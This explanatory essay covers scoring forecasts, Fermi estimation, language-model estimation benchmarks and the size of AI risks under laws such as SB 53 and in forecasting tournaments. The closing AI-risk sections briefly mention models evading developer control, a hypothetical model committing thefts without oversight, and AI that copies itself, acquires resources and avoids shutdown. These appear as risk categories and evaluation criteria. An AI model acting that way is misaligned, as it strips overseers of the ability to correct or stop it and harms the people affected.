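Most benchmarks for forecasting by language models ask yes-or-no questions. On such questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The researchers then converted the models' percentile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a typical outcome. For the quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 when the forecasts were scored with the Brier score and −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS.

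Suppose two forecasters each give a 90% chance that 500 people will fall ill. One puts the remaining 10% on 2,000 cases, and the other puts it on two million. 500 people then fall ill. If the question was whether there would be more than 1,000 cases, both forecasters said 10%, so both get a Brier score of 0.01. But the first forecaster's CRPS is 15, and the second's is 19,995.

Merrill and colleagues recommend using the CRPS or the logarithmic score, or asking about several high thresholds. The logarithmic score wouldn't help in this example, because it depends only on the probability given to what happened, which was 90% for both. The thresholds would have to be very high. For measles, they tested nine, up to a level that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. Those models' worst errors were at values far above any that occurred,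 so a benchmark would need to ask about numbers that nobody would normally think worth asking about.

Even under the CRPS, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can score well if it gives that tail little enough probability. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that expected scores can't reliably separate forecasts by how their extremes behave, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining several scores doesn't solve the problem. The second paper proposes checking directly whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts implied.

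### Ignoring growth and extending it too far

Ordinary forecasters gave Assad's regime nearly the same chance of falling within three months as within six, so they responded too little to time. A model that compounds growth indefinitely makes the opposite error. If an outbreak with 100 new cases a day grows by 10% a day, it reaches about 30,000 new cases a day after 60 days, but after 210 days it would reach 49 billion a day, about six times the world's population. Some weaker models may have scored better on the epidemics by luck, only because they responded less to the growth. Greater sensitivity to quantity therefore helps only if the forecaster also knows where the growth must stop.

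The choice of scale affects whether overestimates or underestimates score worse. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that the ordinary CRPS penalizes overestimating a growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. If a forecaster misjudges growth by one percentage point a day, then after 210 days the error in the number of cases is about eight times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate. They suggest taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, so that the score measures the ratio between forecast and outcome.

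When they did this with forecasts from Europe's COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the rankings changed. Models were penalized more for missing the start of a wave and less for failing to predict a fall after the peak. The correlations in Merrill and colleagues' study all come from scores based on differences, and a score based on ratios might weaken or even reverse them. In the example with 500 cases, a ratio-based score would be 6 times as high for the second forecaster as for the first, not 1,333 times. The difference in cases matters to hospitals planning how many beds they need, but the ratio is a better test of whether a forecaster can tell orders of magnitude apart.

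### A score for estimates of rare events

A different score is possible when researchers know the true probability and want to grade estimates of it. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed one for methods that estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

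B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The formula adds up the distance from the truth at each probability t between q and p, giving extra weight to small probabilities. The setting α controls how much extra weight, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite when p is 0. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by q^(α−2), so that an error by the same factor gives nearly the same loss whether the true probability is 10^-5 or 10^-9.

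The setting α also decides whether overestimates or underestimates cost more. With ε set to 0, tenfold errors cost:

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Related score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.4 | Squared error, as in the Brier score |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Logarithmic score, for small probabilities |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | Itakura–Saito loss, used in earlier work on rare outputs |
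| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 | |

An estimate of exactly 0 is a common failure, because a method that never finds the rare output will give that estimate. The logarithmic score and the Itakura–Saito loss are both infinite in that case. In the tests with α at 1.5, ε was 3.5 × 10^-12, and the penalty for a zero was about 30 when the true probability was one in a billion, ten times the penalty for a tenfold error. When the true probability was 1 in 100,000, the penalty was about 3,400. In effect, a zero gets the same penalty as an estimate of about ε, so the size of the penalty depends on the choice of ε.

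Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for neutral comparisons and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. An optional extra weight makes the rarest events count more. These choices can change which method scores best. In tests on three very small language models, their own method did best or tied for best with α at 1.5, but with α at 2 it lost to an older method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

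The score is best when the estimate equals the true probability, but someone who is unsure of that probability may do better by stating something other than their average belief. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The overall chance of the event is then the average of the two, about 1 in 200,000. With α at 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty, so the estimate with the lowest expected loss is halfway between the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, at 1 in 10 million. That is 50 times too low for calculating expected harm. With α at 2 and no extra weight for rarity, the best estimate is the average.

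## Calculating and comparing in orders of magnitude

Few people can look at a question about millions of birds or a tiny risk and simply know the answer, but they can often guess its parts. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, splits an unknown quantity into factors that someone can guess and then multiplies them. Powers of ten turn the multiplication into addition, because

10^a × 10^b = 10^(a + b)

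so it is easy to see how far each guess moves the answer.

### A worked estimate

Suppose someone compares the oil ponds in the bird survey with cats to judge whether the ponds are a large danger to birds. The first step is to choose the unit and the population, here birds killed per year by pet cats in the United States, because including strays would change the answer several-fold.

The next steps are to split the quantity into factors, write each as a power of ten with a range, and add the exponents:

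| Factor | Guess | Exponent | May be off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US | 340 million | 8.53 | 1 |
| Pet cats per person | 0.2 | −0.70 | 1.5 |
| Share of pet cats that go outdoors | 0.3 | −0.52 | 2 |
| Birds killed per outdoor cat per year | 10 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Birds killed by pet cats per year | 200 million | 8.31 | 4 |

The result of 200 million needs checking against something known. About 7 billion birds breed in the US and Canada, so pet cats would kill roughly 3% as many each year, which is possible. An answer of 200 billion would have to be wrong. In 2013 Scott Loss and colleagues estimated that all US cats kill 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year and attributed about 30% of those deaths, or roughly 0.4 to 1.2 billion, to pets, so 200 million is probably a few times too low.

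Even in the largest version of the survey question, the ponds killed 200,000 birds a year, three orders of magnitude fewer than the estimate for pet cats. An error of a factor of four wouldn't change that conclusion. If owners kept one outdoor cat in a hundred indoors, they would save about 2 million birds, ten times as many as the nets would. The nets could still be the better choice if they are cheap, or if people care more about ducks than about sparrows, but those advantages would have to outweigh the tenfold difference in birds saved.

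### How errors combine

If five factors are each off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, their product is off by 3^5, or 243. Independent errors partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, it is the squares of the errors that add up. A factor of 3 is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so five of them give

0.48 × √5 = 1.07 orders of magnitude

or a factor of about 12. The same rule produced the factor of 4 for the cats. It also shows which guess to improve. Learning exactly how many birds an outdoor cat kills would shrink the uncertainty in that estimate from a factor of 3.9 to 2.2, while learning the exact number of pet cats would only shrink it to 3.7.

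Errors are often correlated, because one optimistic person made all the guesses or took them all from one report. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the product of the five factors is uncertain by a factor of 70 instead of 12.

A range that is symmetric in orders of magnitude also has a mean well above its middle. Suppose the errors are lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the possible values follow a bell curve, and that a factor of 3 is one standard deviation. Then

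mean = median × exp(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. For the five factors, s is ln(3) × √5, or 2.46, so the mean is about 20 times the median. Someone whose middle estimate is 1,000 deaths should expect 20,000 on average, and a calculation of expected harm needs the larger figure.

That factor of 20 is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Half of the mean comes from outcomes more than 400 times the median, which have only a 0.7% chance. If those outcomes are impossible, for example because they would exceed the population at risk, the mean falls sharply. And if "a factor of 3" describes a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth, instead of one standard deviation, the mean is only 3 times the median.

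People usually give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found that when students gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true answer fell outside the range 43% of the time. If the five factors are really uncertain by a factor of 9 each, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 140, and the formula gives a mean 170,000 times the median, a figure that comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

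None of these ranges covers a factor that nobody thought of. Someone who forgot that many cats stay indoors would get 680 million birds and couldn't detect the mistake from the remaining factors. Chains of probabilities are especially vulnerable. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give about 0.1%, and ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%. Someone who judges each step separately may miss that success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely, or that there are other routes to the same outcome. A second estimate from different facts is a better check than more decimal places, provided the two estimates don't share the doubtful factor.

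### Averaging estimates that are far apart

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 3.4%. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 0.1%:

(−5 − 3 − 1) / 3 = −3

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three forecasters has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one. It is then the chance of disaster, and the figure to use for expected harm. The geometric mean is more defensible if all three were estimating the same probability from similar evidence and made random errors, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

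Each mean is sensitive to a different kind of mistake. If the most optimistic forecaster says one in a trillion instead of 0.001%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.0005%, and a forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero. If the most pessimistic forecaster says 30% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean triples, while the geometric mean rises only to 0.14%. Before taking a geometric mean, it makes sense to raise an estimate like one in a trillion to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

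Geometric means of probabilities also don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean is about 0.1% for the three chances that the disaster will happen and 96.5% for the three chances that it won't, which leaves 3.4% unaccounted for. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this and also gives about a 0.1% chance of disaster.

### When splitting a question helps people

In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran new experiments with 280 people, comparing direct guesses with estimates built by splitting the question into factors. Splitting the question made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate for other quantities.

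This is because multiplying guesses also combines their errors. If five guesses are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2.5. That is no improvement for someone who can guess a familiar quantity directly to within a factor of 2, but it is a large improvement for someone whose direct guess could be off by a factor of 100.

There is less evidence about forecasts of events. The Good Judgment Project gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, which improved their Brier scores by 6–11%. But the training covered several techniques, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from breaking questions into parts.

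### Fermi estimates by language models

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fermi problems as a test for AI and collected about 1,000 real ones from quizzes and olympiads. An exact answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 averaged between 0.40 and 0.50. On a single question, a score of 0.5 means the answer is off by a factor of 32. More detailed prompts helped only slightly, raising GPT-4's average from 0.47 to 0.50.

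In the largest recent test, reported in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 of the same problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 12–34% of answers were within half an order of magnitude of the truth, and 30–63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. For each tenfold increase in the true answer, their estimates rose by only 0.52 to 0.79 orders of magnitude. Some of this apparent scope neglect is sensible, because a person who knows little about a quantity should guess closer to typical values. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction on some questions and applied it to others, the best correction pulled the estimates closer together instead of spreading them out.

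Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging 30 unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74–79%. In the typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from mistakes the model repeated every time it saw the same question. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. When copies of a model debated their answers, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed almost the same.

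Averaging works better when a model's answers are scattered around the truth. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) had models guess quantities such as the number of objects in a container, and took the median of 30 answers. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, this helped weak models a lot but didn't help the strongest.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that telling six models to split the question into factors and watch the units lowered the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude. Both this prompt and the original one required the answer before the explanation, so the models couldn't calculate it from factors they had written down. When the models listed the factors first and a calculator multiplied them, the average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Supplying a list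 of useful constants, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the results even worse.

Multiplication was evidently not the models' main weakness. Multiplying several wrong factors can produce a worse answer than making one wrong guess. The format probably made the task harder, since the models had to write bare numbers without reasoning about them first.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shows how much easier the task is when a question supplies the numbers. On probability questions with a single correct answer, a short step-by-step calculation brought the error close to its minimum, while asking for several weighted estimates increased the error.

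It is less clear whether asking for exponents helps. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, each member of a team used a different one of five systems of units, including powers of ten. The change in error could have been due to chance, and the test didn't separate the effect of powers of ten from that of the other systems. In another test, team members used five different methods, one of which was to take the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound. The team's error fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, but after accounting for the number of comparisons, this could also be due to chance.

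Ranges are useful for showing uncertainty only if they are wide enough. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), several small commercial models gave ranges that they were supposed to be 99% sure of, and the ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference:

| Certainty requested from GPT-4o mini | Share of ranges that contained the answer |
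|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

The model hardly distinguished between a 10% and a 1% chance of being wrong. Epstein and colleagues corrected this by measuring how far its ranges missed on practice questions and widening new ranges to match, which brought the share of ranges containing the true answer close to the requested confidence level. This method requires practice questions that have known answers and resemble the real ones.

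The benchmark's answers aren't always reliable. One sample question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10^13. The state covers about 1.2 × 10^11 square metres and a penny about 3 × 10^-4, which gives 4 × 10^14. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of their own questions, but removing those questions changed the results only slightly.

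Fermi problems from quizzes may appear in a model's training data. To avoid this, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on obscure averages, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Six models' estimates were about as good as estimates from five random samples of the data. OpenAI's o4-mini beat an average of five samples 74% of the time on health questions but only 37% of the time on salaries. Combining its estimate with real data usually gave a better answer than the data alone.

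The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. The study's reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

These results are a poor guide to the flagship models of late 2026, because most of the models tested are small or old. Fortuna and Bertalanič also turned off extended reasoning, which would have let the models check their factors before answering.

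### Making an unfamiliar number easier to grasp

Readers need to understand an estimate, even when it is correct. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tested short comparisons called "perspectives", which restate a number as a ratio, a rank or a different unit. In three randomized experiments with more than 3,200 people, perspectives made readers substantially better at remembering numbers, estimating ones they hadn't seen and detecting altered figures.

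These experiments tested understanding, not concern. The choice of comparison can also sway readers. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that $330 billion is about $1,000 per person in the United States. It is also about $2.70 per person per day for a year, which sounds much smaller. A comparison of two programmes needs to use the same unit and population for both.

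Rounding numbers may also help. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein gave readers news stories with either precise or round figures, and concluded that round ones can be easier to recall and use in an estimate. But replacing numbers with words loses too much precision. Schneider and colleagues note that in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "unlikely" means a chance of 0–33%, so the word covers both 30% and one in a million.

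Training can correct some mistakes about size. In 2007 John Opfer and Robert Siegler corrected second graders' placement of numbers near 150 on a line from 0 to 1,000, the part of the line where a logarithmic and a linear scale differ most. The children often changed how they placed numbers along the whole line, sometimes after a single correction. In 2017 Ilyse Resnick and colleagues had university students fit increasingly long periods onto lines of the same length. Afterwards the students made smaller errors about when events in Earth's history took place. Neither study tested whether people's concern for lives or money became more proportional.

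### Logarithmic scales for the public

Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed that scientists describe small probabilities to the public with the number

IS = −log₁₀(p)

so that a certain event scores 0, and each extra point makes an event ten times less likely.

| Event | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow is your birthday | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Lightning strikes you within a year | 1 in 280,000 | 5.4 |
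| Your next five cards are a royal flush | 1 in 650,000 | 5.8 |
| Your ticket wins the Powerball jackpot | about 1 in 120 million | 8.1 |

The scale replaces long denominators with small numbers that are easier to remember, and adding the scores of independent events gives the score for all of them happening. Being struck by lightning on your birthday scores 5.4 + 2.6 = 8.0, making it about as unlikely as winning the jackpot. Ritchie didn't test the scale on readers.

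The scale has a serious drawback, because equal steps on it don't correspond to equal reductions in harm. Ritchie cites NASA's plan to cut the risk of a major space shuttle failure from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 and eventually to one in a million. The scores would be 2.3, 4.0 and 6.0, so the second improvement looks larger. Over 10,000 launches, however, the first would prevent 49 failures and the second about one.

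People also misread logarithmic graphs. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths and asked which of two weeks had seen the larger increase. About 84% answered correctly with an ordinary scale and 41% with a logarithmic one. Logarithms are useful for calculating, but a public report should convert the result back into a number of people or failures.

### Asking about one unit first

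Charities have tried to make donors respond to numbers by changing the order of the questions. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) first asked people how much they would give to help one needy person, and then how much to help the whole group. In one scenario, a kindergarten wanted Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People who first considered one child offered 2.74 times as much for all 20 as people asked only about the group.

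The effect has replicated, although it is smaller. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, ran the scenario twice and found effects of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original study. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Unit Asking*, tested 1,039 people with appeals for children, koalas and burning forests. The average hypothetical donation was $15.03 with the extra question and $8.25 without it.

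That is still far from proportional. If people who saw only the group offered what they would have given to one child, a 1.82-fold increase for 20 children corresponds to a response exponent of 0.20. Depending on the cause, 34% to 53% of people who answered both questions gave the same amount each time.

People can also donate more without becoming more sensitive to scope. In four studies with 2,045 people, *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) found no evidence that donations rose with the size of the group. The extra question produced a single increase, whatever the group's size. A fifth study asked what people would pay for a good instead of what they would donate, and their answers varied with quantity, with or without the extra question.

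Unit asking can even backfire. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, people acting as policymakers became less motivated to help a group after considering an individual from a different project, and more motivated only when the individual belonged to the group. Unit asking is therefore a good way to raise money, but the larger donations are weak evidence that donors value each additional child.

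### When whole powers of ten are too coarse

Rounding to the nearest power of ten can exaggerate or hide differences. On a logarithmic scale, 31,000 rounds down to 10^4 and 32,000 rounds up to 10^5, so they seem to differ tenfold. But 32,000 and 310,000 both round to 10^5, although they differ almost tenfold. Keeping one decimal place in the exponent largely solves this, because a step of 0.1 is a factor of only 1.26.

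The choice between two options often depends on a difference of less than a factor of ten. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one would save an estimated 4,000 lives and the other 12,000. Both numbers are about 10^4, but the difference is 8,000 people. If each estimate is the product of five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, and all ten factors are independent, there is only a 62% chance that the second programme is better.

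The programmes often share factors, such as the number of people at risk or the death rate without treatment. An error in a shared factor raises or lowers both estimates together and leaves their ratio unchanged. If four of the five factors are the same, the chance that the second programme is better rises to 76%, even though both totals are as uncertain as before. It is therefore better to cancel the shared factors first, then focus on estimating the one that differs.

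## Estimating the size of AI risks

The expected harm from an AI failure depends on how much damage it would do, how many chances it has to happen and how likely it is each time. Two people who agree that a risk is "unlikely but catastrophic" may be thinking of numbers that differ by a factor of a million, and they won't find out until they write them down.

### From one death to eight billion

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological,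 radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 rather than 50, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

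OpenAI defines "severe harm" differently in two documents. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as SB 53, severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks, the phrase means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set the second threshold high so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

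| Deaths | Orders of magnitude above one death | What starts at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone (SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027) |
| More than 50 | 1.7 | "Catastrophic risk" in both laws, "severe harm" in the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Thousands | 3 to 4 | "Severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework |
| 820 million | 8.9 | "Catastrophe" in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used 10% of the world's population |
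| 8.2 billion | 9.9 | Human extinction |

The legal meaning of "catastrophic" therefore covers everything from 51 deaths to the end of humanity, a range of more than eight orders of magnitude, compared with two in the bird survey. A low threshold makes sense in a law, because a duty to assess and report risks has to start somewhere. But knowing that a developer has found a catastrophic risk isn't enough to know whether 60 people are in danger or 60 million. SB 53 allows developers to set several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require it, and it doesn't specify how probable a risk has to be to count as "material".

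Counting harm separately for each incident can also miss large total losses. If a model acting without oversight stole $1,000 from each of two million people in unrelated thefts, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold.

Some thresholds are defined by what a model can do, so they can't be placed on a scale of deaths. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still applied the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To estimate the harm, someone would still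 have to work out who could misuse the ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage each attack would do.

### What fits in one box of a risk matrix

Many organisations rank risks using a matrix with a few categories of probability along one side and a few of severity along the other. Suppose one column is for "unlikely" events, with a 1–10% chance, and the next is for "possible" events, with a 10–50% chance. Suppose also that the top row is for "catastrophic" events, with more than 50 deaths.

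| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Box | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 51 | 5.6 | Possible, catastrophic | High |
| B | 9% | 60 | 5.4 | Unlikely, catastrophic | Medium |
| C | 9% | 1 million | 90,000 | Unlikely, catastrophic | Medium |

B and C share a box, and A gets a higher rating than C, although C has about 16,000 times as many expected deaths.

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such errors are built into risk matrices. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two. It does worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as they are for most technologies. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each in half. The risks all lie on the line

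probability = 0.75 − severity

Suppose a risk matrix divides probability and severity into lower and upper halves, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14, and the matrix rates it "low" because both numbers are in the lower half. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.035, but the matrix rates it "medium" because its severity is in the upper half. Among risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, as they do in both examples, every medium risk has a smaller expected harm than every low one, so a manager who relied on the matrix to prioritize them would do worse than one who picked at random.

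Finer categories help, because if each row and column covers a factor of ten, the expected harms of two risks in the same box can differ by at most a factor of 100. But it takes ten rows to get from one death to 8.2 billion, and with that many rows it is easier to write down each risk's probability and number of deaths and multiply them.

### Three percent or 0.38 percent

The best-known estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction come from the 2022 tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, the organisers graded long-range forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but they can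 also score well by correctly guessing a mistaken consensus.

The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means

0.03 × 8.2 billion = 246 million expected deaths

0.0038 × 8.2 billion = 31 million expected deaths

The two figures differ by a factor of 7.9, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. Even the lower one averages about 400,000 deaths a year over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, roughly two-thirds as many as malaria kills. People who accept either figure should therefore agree that the risk deserves serious attention, though they may disagree about how much to spend on it. Consistent with this, both groups of participants gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks.

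The calculation leaves out disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. Superforecasters put the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.13%. If that includes the 0.38% chance of extinction, the remaining 1.75% adds at least

0.0175 × 820 million = 14 million expected deaths

and brings the superforecasters' total to at least 45 million.

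Which risk looks worse can also depend on the severity threshold. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI, but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Someone who asks only which technology is more likely to cause a "catastrophe" will miss that the ranking reverses for extinction.

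Unlike the ordinary forecasters who judged the fate of Assad's regime, these superforecasters took the length of the period into account. They put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million. Their estimate for a period about ten times as long was 3,800 times as high, which gives a response exponent of 3.6. They evidently thought that nearly all the risk lay later in the century.

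### Why discussion didn't close the gap

Experts and superforecasters had four months to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes this as hard to explain if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

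A follow-up project with 22 people who held much stronger views tested whether better discussion would help. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the typical estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 as 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% in the sceptical group, a 250-fold difference, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

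The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. On average, the answer to the best question they found would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. It therefore accounted for 0.01% (1% of 1%), a tenth of their total estimate. Most of the risk they saw lay in futures where the evaluator reached no such conclusion by 2030, so they expected to learn little from the answer.

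The groups' estimates were much closer over 1,000 years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that also included AI causing the human population to fall by at least half and wellbeing to fall sharply. If the risk per year were constant, a 25% risk by 2100 would become 98% over 1,000 years, and a 0.1% risk would become 1.3%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about timing. The concerned group seems to expect most of the danger this century and the sceptics seem to expect most of it later, although the wider definition may explain part of the sceptics' higher figure. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

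### How far to trust the estimates

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

This check suggests that both groups should revise their views about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk to the other's. The revision could matter a lot to the superforecasters. In a separate survey, their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but 1% if AI with human-level general ability or a similarly transformative effect arrived by 2070. Someone who held both views could give at most a 22.5% chance to such AI arriving by 2070, because with any higher chance, that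 scenario alone would contribute more than 0.225%. This is only a rough guide, since medians for different questions can come from different people. The forecasts also closed on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Larger surveys show how unstable such estimates are. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different groups different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

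| Version of the question | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

The third version describes only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it should get a lower probability than the first, but it got double. Adding a 100-year limit made no difference to the median. That is reasonable for someone who expects the danger to come soon, but scope neglect would produce the same result.

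One objection is that neither 3% nor 0.38% is reliable enough to multiply by 8.2 billion, and several facts support it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and changing the format of the question moved the public's median for extinction by almost six orders of magnitude. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and these may have pulled participants towards that number. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median was 0.088%, which would reduce the expected deaths from 31 million to 7 million.

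But distrusting an estimate doesn't justify replacing it with zero. Someone who thought 3%, 0.38% and 0.01% equally likely to be right would have an overall estimate of 1.1%, or about 93 million expected deaths. The chance that an argument for safety is flawed also limits how low an estimate can reasonably go. None of these probabilities is small enough to raise the problem of tiny chances of vast stakes. For example, 0.088% is about 1 in 1,100. The evidence supports only about one significant figure and a wide range, but "somewhere between ten million and a few hundred million expected deaths" is still much more informative than "catastrophic".

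### A billion uses a day

For failures that can happen every time someone uses a model, the number of uses matters as much as the failure rate:

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

A failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 1,000 times a day if people use the model a billion times a day. If a developer cuts the failure rate to a tenth while use grows tenfold, the number of failures stays the same.

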